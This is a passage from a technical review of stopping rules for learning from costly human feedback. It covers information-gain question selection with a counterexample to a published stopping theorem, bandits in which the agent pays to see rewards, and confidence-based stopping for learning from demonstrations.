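Information gain does not have this property. The 2019 paper used ordinary submodularity to prove its stopping theorem and to guarantee that choosing questions greedily is nearly as informative as choosing the best sequence. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer version of the work, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) withdraw the guarantee for greedy selection because information gain is "only submodular, but not *adaptive* submodular". Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Multimodal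 Rewards from Rankings* that the guarantee holds when the robot selects all its questions before seeing any answers.

The longer paper keeps the stopping theorem, although the same objection applies to it. The paper's appendix repeats the 2019 proof, including the appeal to submodularity, in slightly different notation. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), also includes both the theorem and the remark that contradicts its proof.

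### A counterexample

The proof has a gap, and the following counterexample, which is original to this report, shows that the theorem itself is false.

With probability 0.99, a user has no preferences and answers "about equal" to every question. With probability 0.01, the user has ten independent yes-or-no preferences, and each of ten questions reveals one of them without error. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1 bits.

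The first question has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. The user is never unsure, so the information gain is simply the entropy of the answer:

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 2 × 0.005 × log₂(1/0.005) = 0.091 bits

All ten questions are equally informative at the start, so V is −0.009 and the rule stops.

Now suppose the robot asks one question anyway. If the user says "about equal", the robot learns there are no preferences to find and stops. Otherwise, it learns that nine preferences remain to be found, and each of the other nine questions yields a full bit of information at a cost of 0.1.

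| Plan | Information (bits) | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask one question | 0.091 | 0.100 | −0.009 |
| Ask all ten questions | 0.181 | 1.000 | −0.819 |
| Ask one, and continue only if a preference shows up | 0.181 | 0.109 | +0.072 |

The last two plans are equally informative, but the adaptive one costs about a ninth as much because it nearly always ends after one question. The rule goes wrong whenever a question costs between 0.091 and 0.166 bits. The loss also grows with the number of hidden preferences. With a hundred instead of ten, the adaptive plan would have a net value of 0.88 bits at the original cost per question.

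Some simple fixes fail here. One is to divide the value of a batch by its size, which helped in the earlier example of a developer who was 80% sure of the right choice. Here, a batch of two yields 0.05 bits per question and a batch of ten yields 0.018, so batches look worse than a single question. Another is to plan two questions ahead, with the option to stop after the first, but this gives a net value just below zero. Asking looks worthwhile only when the robot plans at least three questions ahead.

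The example is an extreme case of the weighted-sum model, with ten features whose weights are either all zero or all large, and it requires a lopsided prior. Bıyık and colleagues used a uniform prior in their simulations, and with that prior a single answer is unlikely to change the value of later questions so sharply. But a lopsided prior could be realistic for a household robot if most people don't care about most settings and a few care about many of them.

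### What remains true

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) studies the same kind of one-step rule for programs that decide how long to simulate before choosing an action. The paper proves that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy continues too. It also proves that stopping is right when no later observation could make the one-step rule continue, which is the condition that defines the monotone case. The payoff in the paper is the value of the chosen action, but the same reasoning works when the payoff is information. In the counterexample, the monotone condition fails after the first sign of a preference.

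A robot can rarely check every possible future, but it could simulate some by drawing weights from its posterior, generating answers and checking whether V ever becomes positive. This would miss rare but important cases unless the sample was large. A random sample of 100 users from the counterexample has a 37% chance of containing nobody with preferences. The ordinary calculation of information gain also uses a sample, so it has the same weakness. If the sample contained nobody with preferences, the robot would estimate that the first question yields no information.

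Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy makes, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the counterexample, perfect information is worth 0.181 bits, so the best plan asks at most 1.8 questions on average. Stopping is therefore certainly right once the total remaining uncertainty is smaller than the cost of one question. This test works when the set of possible rewards is finite. If the weights are continuous, there is always more to learn about their exact values, so the robot would have to apply the test to a coarser question, such as which of several behaviours is best.

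### Stopping in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues tested the approach on four simulated tasks: controlling an abstract linear system, driving near another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching for a target with a robot arm among obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights. They measured learning by the average cosine similarity between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior, where 1 is a perfect match. Choosing questions by information gain improved this score faster than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers.

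The main stopping test used a cost that favours questions that are easy to interpret:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference − second-largest feature difference)

If two trajectories differ by 2.0 units in speed and by no more than 0.5 in anything else, the question costs ε − 1.5. If they differ equally in speed and distance from the other car, and less in everything else, the question costs ε.

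The constant ε largely determines when the robot stops. To set it, the experimenters ran 100 simulated users and found the point at which each user's similarity score had levelled off, meaning that three successive scores fell within a band 0.02 wide. For each user, they recorded the value of ε that would make V exactly zero at that point, then averaged these values and tested the result on 100 new users. This procedure requires the true weights, which a robot learning from a real person does not have. It also makes ε a threshold calibrated to stop the robot when learning usually levels off, rather than a measure of anyone's time or effort.

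On all four tasks, the robot stopped when its total information minus total cost was close to the maximum. A second test with the same cost for every question gave similar results. The experiments are a useful check that the rule behaves sensibly, but they are weak evidence that it finds the best stopping time, because the measure of success adds up the same net values (information minus cost) that the rule uses. This total peaks where the net values turn negative, which is also where the rule stops, so the result mainly shows that net values tended to stay negative afterwards. The experiments also did not compare the rule with plans that look further ahead.

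Asking a fixed number of questions would be simpler and might work almost as well. The graphs show the average total after each number of questions, and the robot's stopping times cluster near the peak. A developer who had run the same simulations could choose the number at the peak. In *When, Where, How*, a fixed stopping point did almost as well.

### What the user study tested

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing experiments, and twelve in an experiment with a physical Fetch robot. In each experiment, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

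Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three experiments. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to report that they couldn't see a difference. At the end of these two experiments, each participant compared two trajectories, one based on the weights learned by each method. Participants significantly preferred the one from information gain. The researchers left this comparison out of the Fetch experiment because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

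This is good evidence, though from a small group, for how the robot chooses questions. It does not test the stopping rule, because everyone answered the same number of questions. Nobody checked whether a robot that stopped by itself would have satisfied its user, or whether users would have preferred it to stop sooner.

### Confident mistakes

Information gain depends on how unsure the robot is, so if its posterior is concentrated on the wrong weights, every question looks uninformative and the robot stops asking.

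The robot may stop before it has learned the right weights if its model of the person is inaccurate. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of how people choose. Suppose the robot assumes that a person's choices are 90% reliable when the true figure is 75%. For a question that splits the posterior evenly, it expects 0.53 bits of information when the answer carries 0.19. At first, the robot overvalues questions. But it also trusts each answer too much, so its uncertainty shrinks too fast and it may stop too early.

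Poor demonstrations can have a similar effect. In the longer paper, the person first shows the robot what to do, and the robot uses this to form its starting probabilities. In simulations that used volume removal, a robot given one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot given none learned from 30 on the driving task, 35 on the spacecraft landing task, and 20 on the arm reaching task. But on the arm task, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. According to the paper, good demonstrations are hard to give on that task, so extra ones can concentrate the probabilities further from the truth. A stopping rule based on information gain would count this false confidence as progress.

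### Bits, money and behaviour

Subtracting a cost from an information gain only makes sense if both are in the same unit. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) states the general condition that the cost of computing and the quality of the final decision must share a common scale of utility. People's time is measured in minutes or money and the robot's uncertainty in bits, so someone has to decide how much time or money one bit is worth.

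It is hard to say how much of a person's time a bit of information should be worth. In one of the longer paper's user studies, several participants complained about the roughly 45 seconds the robot took to generate each question. If a designer set the cost of that wait at 0.1 bits, a full bit would be worth seven and a half minutes of the person's time, and the theory gives no way to tell whether that is too much or too little.

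Another problem with the interpretability cost is that it combines bits with feature differences measured in standard deviations. A choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit, but among 500,000 random pairs, some could easily differ by several standard deviations in one feature and hardly at all in the others. For such pairs, the lower interpretability cost can outweigh any difference in information.

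Even with an agreed exchange rate, some bits are worth much more than others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person strongly objects to a shortcut. Taking it against their wishes would cost $1,000, while the longer route always costs $20. Without asking, the robot should take the shortcut, with an expected loss of $10. A reliable answer would reduce the expected loss to 20 cents, so asking is worth $9.80. But the answer yields only 0.08 bits, and if the exchange rate sets the threshold at 0.1 bits, the robot doesn't ask. Now suppose the person is equally likely to prefer either of two grips on a cup, and the wrong one costs them a cent. That question yields a full bit, so the robot asks it, although the answer is worth only half a cent.

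Tuisov proves that a question's information gain equals its one-step value when the final task is to report probabilities and the penalty is the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. When a robot has to choose an action instead, ranking questions by information gain can select one with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best question's value. Information gain still limits a question's value if the possible loss is bounded, because a question that reveals very little cannot be worth a large share of that loss.

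Many bits about a reward function do not affect behaviour at all. If a person's weight on avoiding obstacles has 16 equally likely values, finding the right one takes four bits, but all four are useless if the robot works on an empty table. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, with Bıyık as a co-author, therefore replace information gain with a measure of agreement between reward functions. Their robot chooses the question with the highest value of

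E over answers of E[ f(R, R′) ]

where R and R′ are two reward functions drawn from the posterior after the answer, and f measures how similarly they behave. The designer can choose f to reflect, for example, whether the two rank trajectories in the same way.

They tested this on an artificial problem, on a simulated feeding robot and on a set of Reddit comments, using simulated answers in all three. Each test involved learning a reward in one setting and using it in another, such as on a different model of robot arm. The new method's rewards fitted the second setting up to 85% better than those learned by information gain. Information gain should do worst when the setting changes, since it doesn't account for where the robot will use the reward, so the new method's advantage may be smaller when the setting stays the same.

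Ellis and colleagues' measure suggests a stopping rule, though they did not test one. Once all the reward functions that remain likely rank trajectories the same way, further questions no longer help, no matter how uncertain the weights are. To stop earlier, the designer needs to know how much an improvement in agreement is worth.

Regret is easier to compare with the cost of a question because it is measured in reward. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for the two plausible sets of weights that would lose the most reward if one were mistaken for the other, then asks the person to choose between the best trajectory for each. This method found the best trajectory faster than choosing questions by information gain did, but the robot must be able to compute the best trajectory for any set of weights. A related approach stops once the expected loss from the learned behaviour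 is small enough.

A one-step rule is still unsafe when value is measured in reward. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that the value of information for a decision is not submodular either, as in the example of the developer who was 80% sure. With reward as the unit, even the fixed-list version of the stopping proof fails at step 3.

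## An agent that pays to see each reward

A robot that measures what it learns in bits must convert those bits into the units of cost before it can subtract the cost of a question. Active reinforcement learning avoids this conversion by measuring both in reward. The agent acts and earns a reward in every round, but it sees the reward only if it pays a cost c. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) gives the example of a clinical trial. The treatment either helps the patient or doesn't, but the doctors find out only by running an expensive test.

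A label here is one observed reward, not a comparison of two outputs. This simpler setting makes it possible to prove how many labels are worth buying.

### Regret that includes the price of looking

The basic version is a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. The agent has K options, each of which pays a random reward with a fixed but unknown average. It picks one option in each of T rounds. Its regret is

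regret = E[ sum over all rounds of (μ* − R + cQ) ]

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, R is the reward earned in that round, and Q is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two options give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.5, seeing a reward costs 1, and there are 1,000 rounds. An agent that tries each option 20 times, sees every reward, and then sticks with the option that has the higher average pays 40 for labels and loses an expected 4 in reward by trying the worse option. It also has about a 9% chance of choosing the wrong option, which adds roughly 18, so its expected regret, including label costs, is about 62. An agent that picks at random every round and never pays to see a reward has an expected regret of 100.

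Krueger and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agent sees the reward as soon as it pays for it and can ask only about the action it has just taken. Unlike the household robot, which could ask about imagined movements, this agent has to try a bad option to learn that it is bad.

### Why the exact value of a look is intractable

An ideal agent would pay whenever it expected one more observation to raise its future reward, net of later label costs, by more than c. In principle, backward induction can compute when to pay. If every reward is 0 or 1, the agent's beliefs about an option depend only on how many ones and zeros it has seen, so K options require 2K counts. Krueger and colleagues say there are on the order of n^(2K) belief states for n rounds. With two options and 40 rounds, there are about 136,000 possible sets of counts, which a laptop can handle. With 10,000 rounds there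 are about 400 trillion, and a third option multiplies that by more than three million.

The usual shortcuts in reinforcement learning do not help an agent decide when to pay to see a reward. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable plausible rewards were the true ones, and an agent that uses Thompson sampling does the same with one set of rewards drawn from its posterior. Both plan as if they already knew the rewards, so they expect no benefit from paying to see them and never do. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that trial-and-error learning fails too. Taking an action and paying to see its reward returns c less than taking the same action without paying, so the agent learns not to pay.

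The one-step rule does buy some labels, but it tends to stop too soon, as it did for the developer who was 80% sure.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues' own method estimates how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, and prices them together. The agent pays for a look if

c × m < α × (expected regret of committing now)

Here m is the estimated number of consecutive observations needed to bring the second-best option level with the best. The expected regret of committing now is the most that perfect information could save over the remaining rounds. The developer tunes the constant α. Once the condition fails, the agent commits to the option that currently looks best.

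To estimate m, the agent computes 2 × ((n + 1) × gap)² for each rival option, where n is how many times it has observed that option and gap is how far the option's estimated average trails the leader's. It takes the smallest result and rounds up. The formula uses a square because closing the gap requires the total of the n observations to shift by about n times the gap, and random fluctuations in a total grow only as the square root of the number of observations.

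Suppose the agent has observed the runner-up 19 times and it trails by 0.1. Then m is 2 × (20 × 0.1)² = 8, and at a price of 2 per observation, changing the agent's mind would cost 16. If committing now has an expected loss of 0.02 per round over the 10,000 remaining rounds, the expected regret is 200. With α at 0.1, the right-hand side is 20, which is more than 16, so the agent pays to see another reward. If the expected loss were 0.01 per round, the right-hand side would be 10 and the agent would commit.

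The earlier 80% example shows why the formula needs α. Two labels could change that developer's choice, and committing at once had an expected regret of 0.2L. With α = 1, a developer following the heuristic would buy labels at any price below 0.1L, but even under the best plan, buying labels was worthwhile only below about 0.054L. Setting α to 0.54 would give the correct limit in this example, but other problems need other values.

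In simulations of 10,000 rounds, at label prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat its rivals but performed more consistently across the two prices. On a problem with six options, it had slightly lower average regret than buying a fixed number of observations, and its results depended less on the tuned constant. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, tested it on pairs of options and found that it committed earlier than their own methods, and much more often to the wrong option. Those mistakes do little harm when the options are close or few rounds remain, but the harm becomes large as the gap or the number of rounds grows.

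### Tree search on small problems

Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the ideal agent with an algorithm called BAMCP++. It draws possible worlds from the agent's posterior, simulates many futures in them, and builds a tree of what the agent might do and see. It then takes the action with the best average result. The algorithm converges on the best possible policy as the number of simulations grows without limit.

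An earlier algorithm, BAMCP, has the same guarantee but in practice almost never paid to see a reward. Its simulated agent did not use the rewards it saw, so paying c to see one seemed to bring no benefit. In BAMCP++, the simulated agent learns from the rewards it sees as each simulated future unfolds. BAMCP++ also averages several simulated futures before it decides which branches to explore further.

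In the first test, the agent chose between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Seeing a reward cost 0.5, and runs lasted at most 40 rounds. The benchmark was the reward of an agent that already knew the better option, minus the cost of three looks. With 200,000 simulations, BAMCP++ came close to this benchmark in runs of more than 15 rounds. It did worse in shorter runs, even at 12 rounds, where the ideal agent would still look. In so short a run, a look is worth its cost only if the agent plays almost perfectly afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes. At 15 rounds, the algorithm still rated looking below not looking after 100,000 simulations.

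This problem has fewer belief states than BAMCP++ used simulations, so it can be solved exactly, and an exact solution would have been a better benchmark. Tucker and colleagues later repeated the test and found that the mind-changing heuristic also stayed close to the three-look benchmark, in shorter runs and with far less computation.

Tree search helps more when actions lead to new situations, called states. Some states are unavoidable, such as the opening position in chess, and learning their rewards cannot improve any decision. Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, which observes the reward the first N times it tries each action in each state. They used 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, and some "fork" tasks with only one real choice. That choice comes first in an early fork, so all the later rewards matter, and last in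 a late fork, so only the rewards at the fork matter. The table gives average returns after label costs, using the larger version of each fork.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
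| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks and the shorter forks, but First-N beat it on both longer forks. The longer early fork has only ten states, but its 50 episodes of five steps make the tree of possible futures vastly larger, and BAMCP++ was given no extra simulations to search it. The tasks also happened to suit First-N, because all the rewards were equally easy to estimate and a single value of N therefore worked for every action.

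### Why regret grows as T^(2/3)

Tucker and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is some problem on which its regret, including label costs, is at least of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3). This scaling comes from problems whose options are hard to tell apart.

Suppose two options differ by Δ in average reward. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations, which cost c/Δ² at a price of c each. Choosing the wrong option in all T rounds loses TΔ. The observations cost less than the mistake when Δ is large and more when Δ is small. The hardest gap is the one where the two costs are equal, Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3) T^(2/3). With a million rounds and a price of 1, that gap is 0.01 and both costs are 10,000.

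In an ordinary bandit, where seeing rewards is free, each trial of the worse option loses Δ. Telling the options apart takes about 1/Δ² trials, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. Choosing the worse option in all T rounds would lose TΔ. The two losses are equal at Δ = 1/√T, so the worst-case regret is about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. When the agent must pay to see each reward, close options are expensive to tell apart because the price does not shrink with the gap.

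The proof uses K coins that give a reward of 1 for heads. All are fair except one, which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. Tucker and colleagues show that n observations can change the probability of any event by at most ε√n, compared with its probability if every coin were fair. An agent that buys far fewer than 1/ε² labels therefore behaves much as if all the coins were fair, and it usually fails to identify the better one. With ε set to (c/T)^(1/3), buying about 1/ε² labels costs c^(1/3) T^(2/3).

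As written, the proof works only for more than six options, because the bound contains a factor of K − 6. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove a lower bound for two or more options that also grows as the cube root of K. Both results are for the worst case. If one option is better by a fixed margin, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

### How many observations to buy

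A similar calculation gives a number of labels. Suppose the agent buys N observations and spreads them evenly, so that each option gets N/K. The error in each estimated average is then about √(K/N), and an agent that picks the highest estimate loses at most about that much per round. The total cost is roughly

cN + T√(K/N)

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives c = (T√K / 2) × N^(−3/2), and therefore

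N = (T√K / 2c)^(2/3)

This ignores constant factors. For a million rounds and two options, the results are:

| Price of a label, c | Observations, N | Spent on labels | Reward lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 15,900 | 23,800 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,100 | 34,200 | 51,300 |

A tenfold rise in the price of a label cuts the best number of labels, N, by a factor of 4.6 and slightly more than doubles the total of label spending and lost reward. At the best N, the agent always spends half as much on labels as it loses in reward. The total is fairly flat near this N. Buying twice as many labels raises it by 14%, and buying half as many raises it by 11%.

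The price c is in units of reward, and rewards here range from 0 to 1. If the best reply a chatbot could give is worth one cent more to the developer than the worst, and a label costs 50 cents, then c is 50 and the formula gives about 580 labels for a million replies. The number of observations grows more slowly than the number of rounds. At c = 1, the formula gives about 790,000 observations for a billion rounds, or 0.08% of rounds, compared with 0.8% for a million rounds.

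The recommended number of labels depends heavily on the constants in the formula. Tucker and colleagues turn the formula into a method called Fixed-N, which runs a standard bandit algorithm and buys only the first N labels. For one such algorithm, they use a constant from a worst-case guarantee that is about 31 times the √2 used for the table. This raises the recommendation for a million rounds at c = 1 from 7,900 labels to about 79,000.

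The same constant explains why, in their repeat of the 40-round test, Fixed-N did worse than an agent that chose at random. With that constant, Fixed-N sets a target of about 100 labels for a 40-round problem, so the agent pays in every round. When they loosened the guarantee far beyond what the theory allows, Fixed-N performed about as well as the mind-changing heuristic. For short runs, a developer should therefore set the constant by simulation.

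Fixed-N also collects the same number of labels whether the options are nearly equal or far apart. When one option is clearly better, a few dozen of the 7,900 labels may be enough, and the rest are wasted.

### Options with different prices

The formula treats every option as unrelated to the others and equally expensive to check, which often isn't true of human feedback. Schur and colleagues note that judging a short factual answer is cheap, while judging a long mathematical derivation or a piece of code can require an expert. For unrelated options, their lower bound replaces Kc with the sum of all the prices, so one very expensive option can largely determine the bound.

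When options are similar, a label on one is also evidence about the others, so the agent can learn about an expensive option by buying labels on cheap ones that resemble it. Schur and colleagues' algorithm C3-GP does this by keeping a range of plausible average rewards for each option. It gives priority to options that could still beat the current favourite and are cheap to check, and it stops once no other option could plausibly be better by enough to justify the price.

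In one test, the experimenters raised the price of labels for a single option and kept the price for all the others at 1. C3-GP's regret hardly changed, while the older methods' regret rose. The comparison favours C3-GP, because the older methods assume a single price and the experimenters ran them with the highest one. The rewards also came from the kind of smooth random function that C3-GP assumes. C3-GP also beat the older methods on data from a real power plant, though with only 16 options. A reward model generalises from one output to similar ones, so it needs far fewer labels than the number of options would suggest.

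### Buying first and then committing

Schur and colleagues prove that the agent can buy all its observations first without increasing its expected regret. For any policy, however it mixes paid and unpaid rounds, there is a two-phase policy with the same expected regret on every problem. The two-phase policy pays to see the reward in every round up to some point, then repeats a single action without paying to see any more rewards.

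Krueger and colleagues had given a short argument that applies to the best policy. An agent that doesn't pay to see a reward enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so if seeing a reward isn't worth the cost now, it won't be later. The theorem of Schur and colleagues is more general because it covers every policy, including those that make random choices, and allows a different cost for each action.

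The proof builds the two-phase policy by running a simulated copy of the original:

1. When the copy takes an action and pays to look, the agent takes that action in the real world, pays, and gives the copy the result.
2. When the copy takes an action without looking, the agent does nothing in the real world. It writes the action on a list and lets the copy continue. The copy would have seen nothing in that round anyway, so it behaves exactly as the original would.
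3. When the copy has finished all T rounds, the agent draws one action at random from the list and repeats it for all the real rounds that remain.

Suppose a ten-round policy looks at the reward three times, plays A without looking four times, and plays B without looking three times. If B is worse than A by 0.1 per round, the policy loses 0.3 over the seven rounds in which it doesn't look. The two-phase version plays the same option in all seven of these rounds, choosing A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. Its expected loss over them is 3/7 × 7 × 0.1, which is also 0.3. The rounds with looking are the same in both versions, so the totals match.

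The two policies lose the same amount on average, but in the example the original always loses 0.3, while the two-phase version loses either nothing or 0.7. A developer who cares about the worst outcome as well as the average could reasonably prefer the original. An agent that commits to the option with the best estimate, instead of drawing from the list, will usually do better than either.

The theorem reduces the problem to deciding when to stop buying observations and which action to repeat, but it doesn't give the number of observations to buy.

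### What breaks without the assumptions

The rearrangement works only if the rewards don't drift, so that a label bought in round 5 is as good as one bought in round 5,000. Suppose an agent commits to A, whose average reward is 0.6 compared with 0.5 for B, and A's average falls to 0.3 after 100,000 of the million rounds. The agent loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 900,000 rounds, or 180,000 in all, and never detects the change because it has stopped buying labels. If it had kept buying one label every thousand rounds, it would have spent 900 more at c = 1 and probably detected the change within a few tens of thousands of rounds. Training a language model breaks the assumption similarly, because old labels become stale as the policy changes.

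The theorem also needs a single action to commit to. A news site that chooses articles for different readers has no such action, and the most informative reader may arrive late. For this case, Tucker and colleagues propose a rule that decides afresh for each reader. The agent keeps an upper bound on its regret per round and buys a label if

(rounds left) × (bound now − bound after the label) > c

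The rule forecasts a worst-case bound only one label ahead. This bound can shrink even when the label would not change the agent's choice, so the rule is less likely to stop too early than a one-step rule based on the value of the next decision. On data from Yahoo's front page, it did as well as a regression model trained on all the data for free. Fixed-N did worse because it bought more labels than necessary.

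When actions lead to new states, the agent cannot freely choose the order in which it observes rewards, because it must reach a state before it can observe a reward there. In the late fork, the best agent passes through the unavoidable states without observing their rewards, observes the reward at the fork, and repeats this in the next episode. BAMCP++ learned this alternating pattern.

The agent must also learn nothing from rounds it doesn't pay for. Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent moving between states sees where its actions lead without paying, so it may do best to explore for free first and then buy labels only where the rewards could affect a decision. Similarly, a chatbot developer has a reason to wait before paying for labels if users send complaints for free, or if the developer expects labels to get cheaper.

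Finally, the agent has to know how long the run will last, both to simulate its copy to the end and to calculate N. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) note in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* that it is unclear how long to explore when the length is unknown, though their setting limits queries without putting a price on them. Tucker and colleagues start with a guess and double it each time the run outlasts it, keeping the old data. The doubling did no harm in their tests. With two options and c = 1, the simple formula gives 79 labels for 1,000 rounds and 126 for 2,000, so an agent that first guesses 1,000 rounds stops buying labels, then starts again when it doubles its guess.

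### Stopping early when options are nearly equal

An agent that insists on finding the best option looks at the most rewards when the top options are close in value, even though choosing between them then matters little. Merlis and colleagues prove this for the extreme case, where two options are tied for best. In standard settings, if an agent keeps its regret low on every possible problem, the number of times it looks must then grow faster than the logarithm of T. With a single best option, a number of looks proportional to the logarithm can be enough, so the agent uses the extra looks in a tie to try to separate options that are equally good.

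Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, study when to give up. Their learner samples the options, recommends one, and then stops. It tries to minimise

(expected gap between the best option and the recommended one) + c × (expected number of samples)

The gap counts only once, so c here corresponds to the label price divided by the number of rounds in the earlier problem. With a price of 1 and 10,000 rounds, c would be 0.0001.

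For two options whose rewards have standard deviation σ, sampling is worthwhile when the gap is above about (σ²c)^(1/3), the hardest gap from the earlier calculation. For smaller gaps, the total cost of guessing at random is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

With σ = 1 and c = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.046. If the true gap is 0.5, guessing has an expected loss of 0.25, while 81 samples of each option cost 0.016 and almost always reveal the better one. If the gap is 0.04, guessing has an expected loss of only 0.02. Taking 400 samples of each option would cost 0.08 but reduce the expected loss by only 0.009, because it would still leave a 29% chance of choosing wrongly. Reaching 99% confidence with a fixed sample would take about 6,800 samples of each option and cost about 1.4, while the loss from choosing wrongly is at most 0.04.

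Guessing is only approximately optimal below the threshold. With normally distributed rewards and a gap of 0.04, one sample of each option costs 0.0002 and reduces the expected loss by about 0.00045. The net saving is only about 1% of the expected loss from guessing.

A real learner doesn't know the gap, so Harding and Kandasamy's algorithm, DBCARE, combines two ways of stopping. It samples the remaining options in turn and drops any that are clearly worse. If only one is left, the algorithm stops and recommends that option. It also stops when each remaining option reaches a maximum number of samples, and then recommends the one with the highest average. In the example, with two options, the maximum is 256 samples each. If that many samples have not separated the options, the gap is probably too small to justify more sampling.

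They ran 100,000 simulations at this price for each of a range of gaps. A fixed budget of 10 samples did badly at moderate gaps, and one of 500 samples was wasteful at large gaps. Rules that stopped sampling at 90% or 99% confidence did badly at small gaps. DBCARE did well at every gap tested.

Tucker and colleagues tested the same idea in the repeated problem. Their Worth-it-Width algorithm commits to its current choice once no other option could plausibly beat it by more than a set amount per round. For two options, a million rounds and c = 1, that amount is about 0.05 with their usual settings. A version without this early stop performed similarly when the options' rewards were far apart, but did worse when the rewards were close and the label price was 10 or more.

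The case for stopping early depends on how the developer counts mistakes. Harding and Kandasamy also analyse a learner that receives the same penalty for any wrong choice, however small the gap. The threshold then falls from 0.046 to 0.01, and DBCARE's maximum rises from 256 samples per option to about 1,840. Held-out accuracy counts mistakes the same way, since misranking two nearly equal outputs lowers it as much as preferring a terrible output to a good one. A developer who keeps buying labels until accuracy stops rising may therefore buy many for pairs where the choice hardly matters.

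## Stopping once the learned behaviour is good enough with high confidence

Many people who teach a robot to put dishes away could say how far below ideal its work may fall, but few could express the effort of a demonstration in units of reward. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) turns that limit into a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot calculates how far short of ideal its current behaviour could plausibly be, and it stops asking for more once it is 95% confident that the shortfall is within the limit. Under this rule, the robot doesn't keep asking because of uncertainty about rewards that never affect its choices, which can happen under a rule based on information gain.

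A label in this setting is a demonstration. It is a single action in a single situation for simple tasks, such as one move on a grid, and a whole trajectory for tasks with continuous movement.

### Loss relative to the best policy and a random one

Like the household robot, this one treats the person's reward as a weighted sum of known features and keeps a posterior over the weights. It updates this posterior with a model of how people act:

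P(action a in state s | R) ∝ e^(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward, under reward function R, from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to β times the difference between their Q values.

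The robot follows the policy that is best under the most probable reward function. Trinh and colleagues measure its shortfall as

normalised loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

where each V is the expected total reward of a policy under the same reward function. If the best policy earns 10, random actions earn 2 and the robot earns 9, the loss is 1/8, or 0.125. A loss of 1 means the robot does no better than random, and a harmful policy can score above 1. Without the division, a limit would be hard to interpret, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the raw loss.

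### Reading the bound from sorted samples

The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it draws many from its posterior and calculates the loss of its policy under each. The 95% value at risk is the level that the loss stays within with 95% posterior probability. The robot stops when

95% value at risk of the normalised loss ≤ ε

where ε is the person's limit.

With 100 sampled losses in ascending order, the obvious estimate of the value at risk is the 95th. But a sample can contain too few bad cases by chance, so the robot reads a value slightly further up the list, at rank

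k = Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

With N = 100 samples and α = 0.95, k is 99. The 99th value is at least as high as the true value at risk in about 96% of samples.

Suppose the limit is 0.30 and these are the six largest of the 100 losses:

| Rank | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After four demonstrations | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| After five demonstrations | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

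After four demonstrations, the 95th value is within the limit but the bound, 0.34, is not, so the robot asks for another demonstration. After five, the bound is 0.23 and the robot stops, even though one of the sampled reward functions still gives a loss above 0.30.

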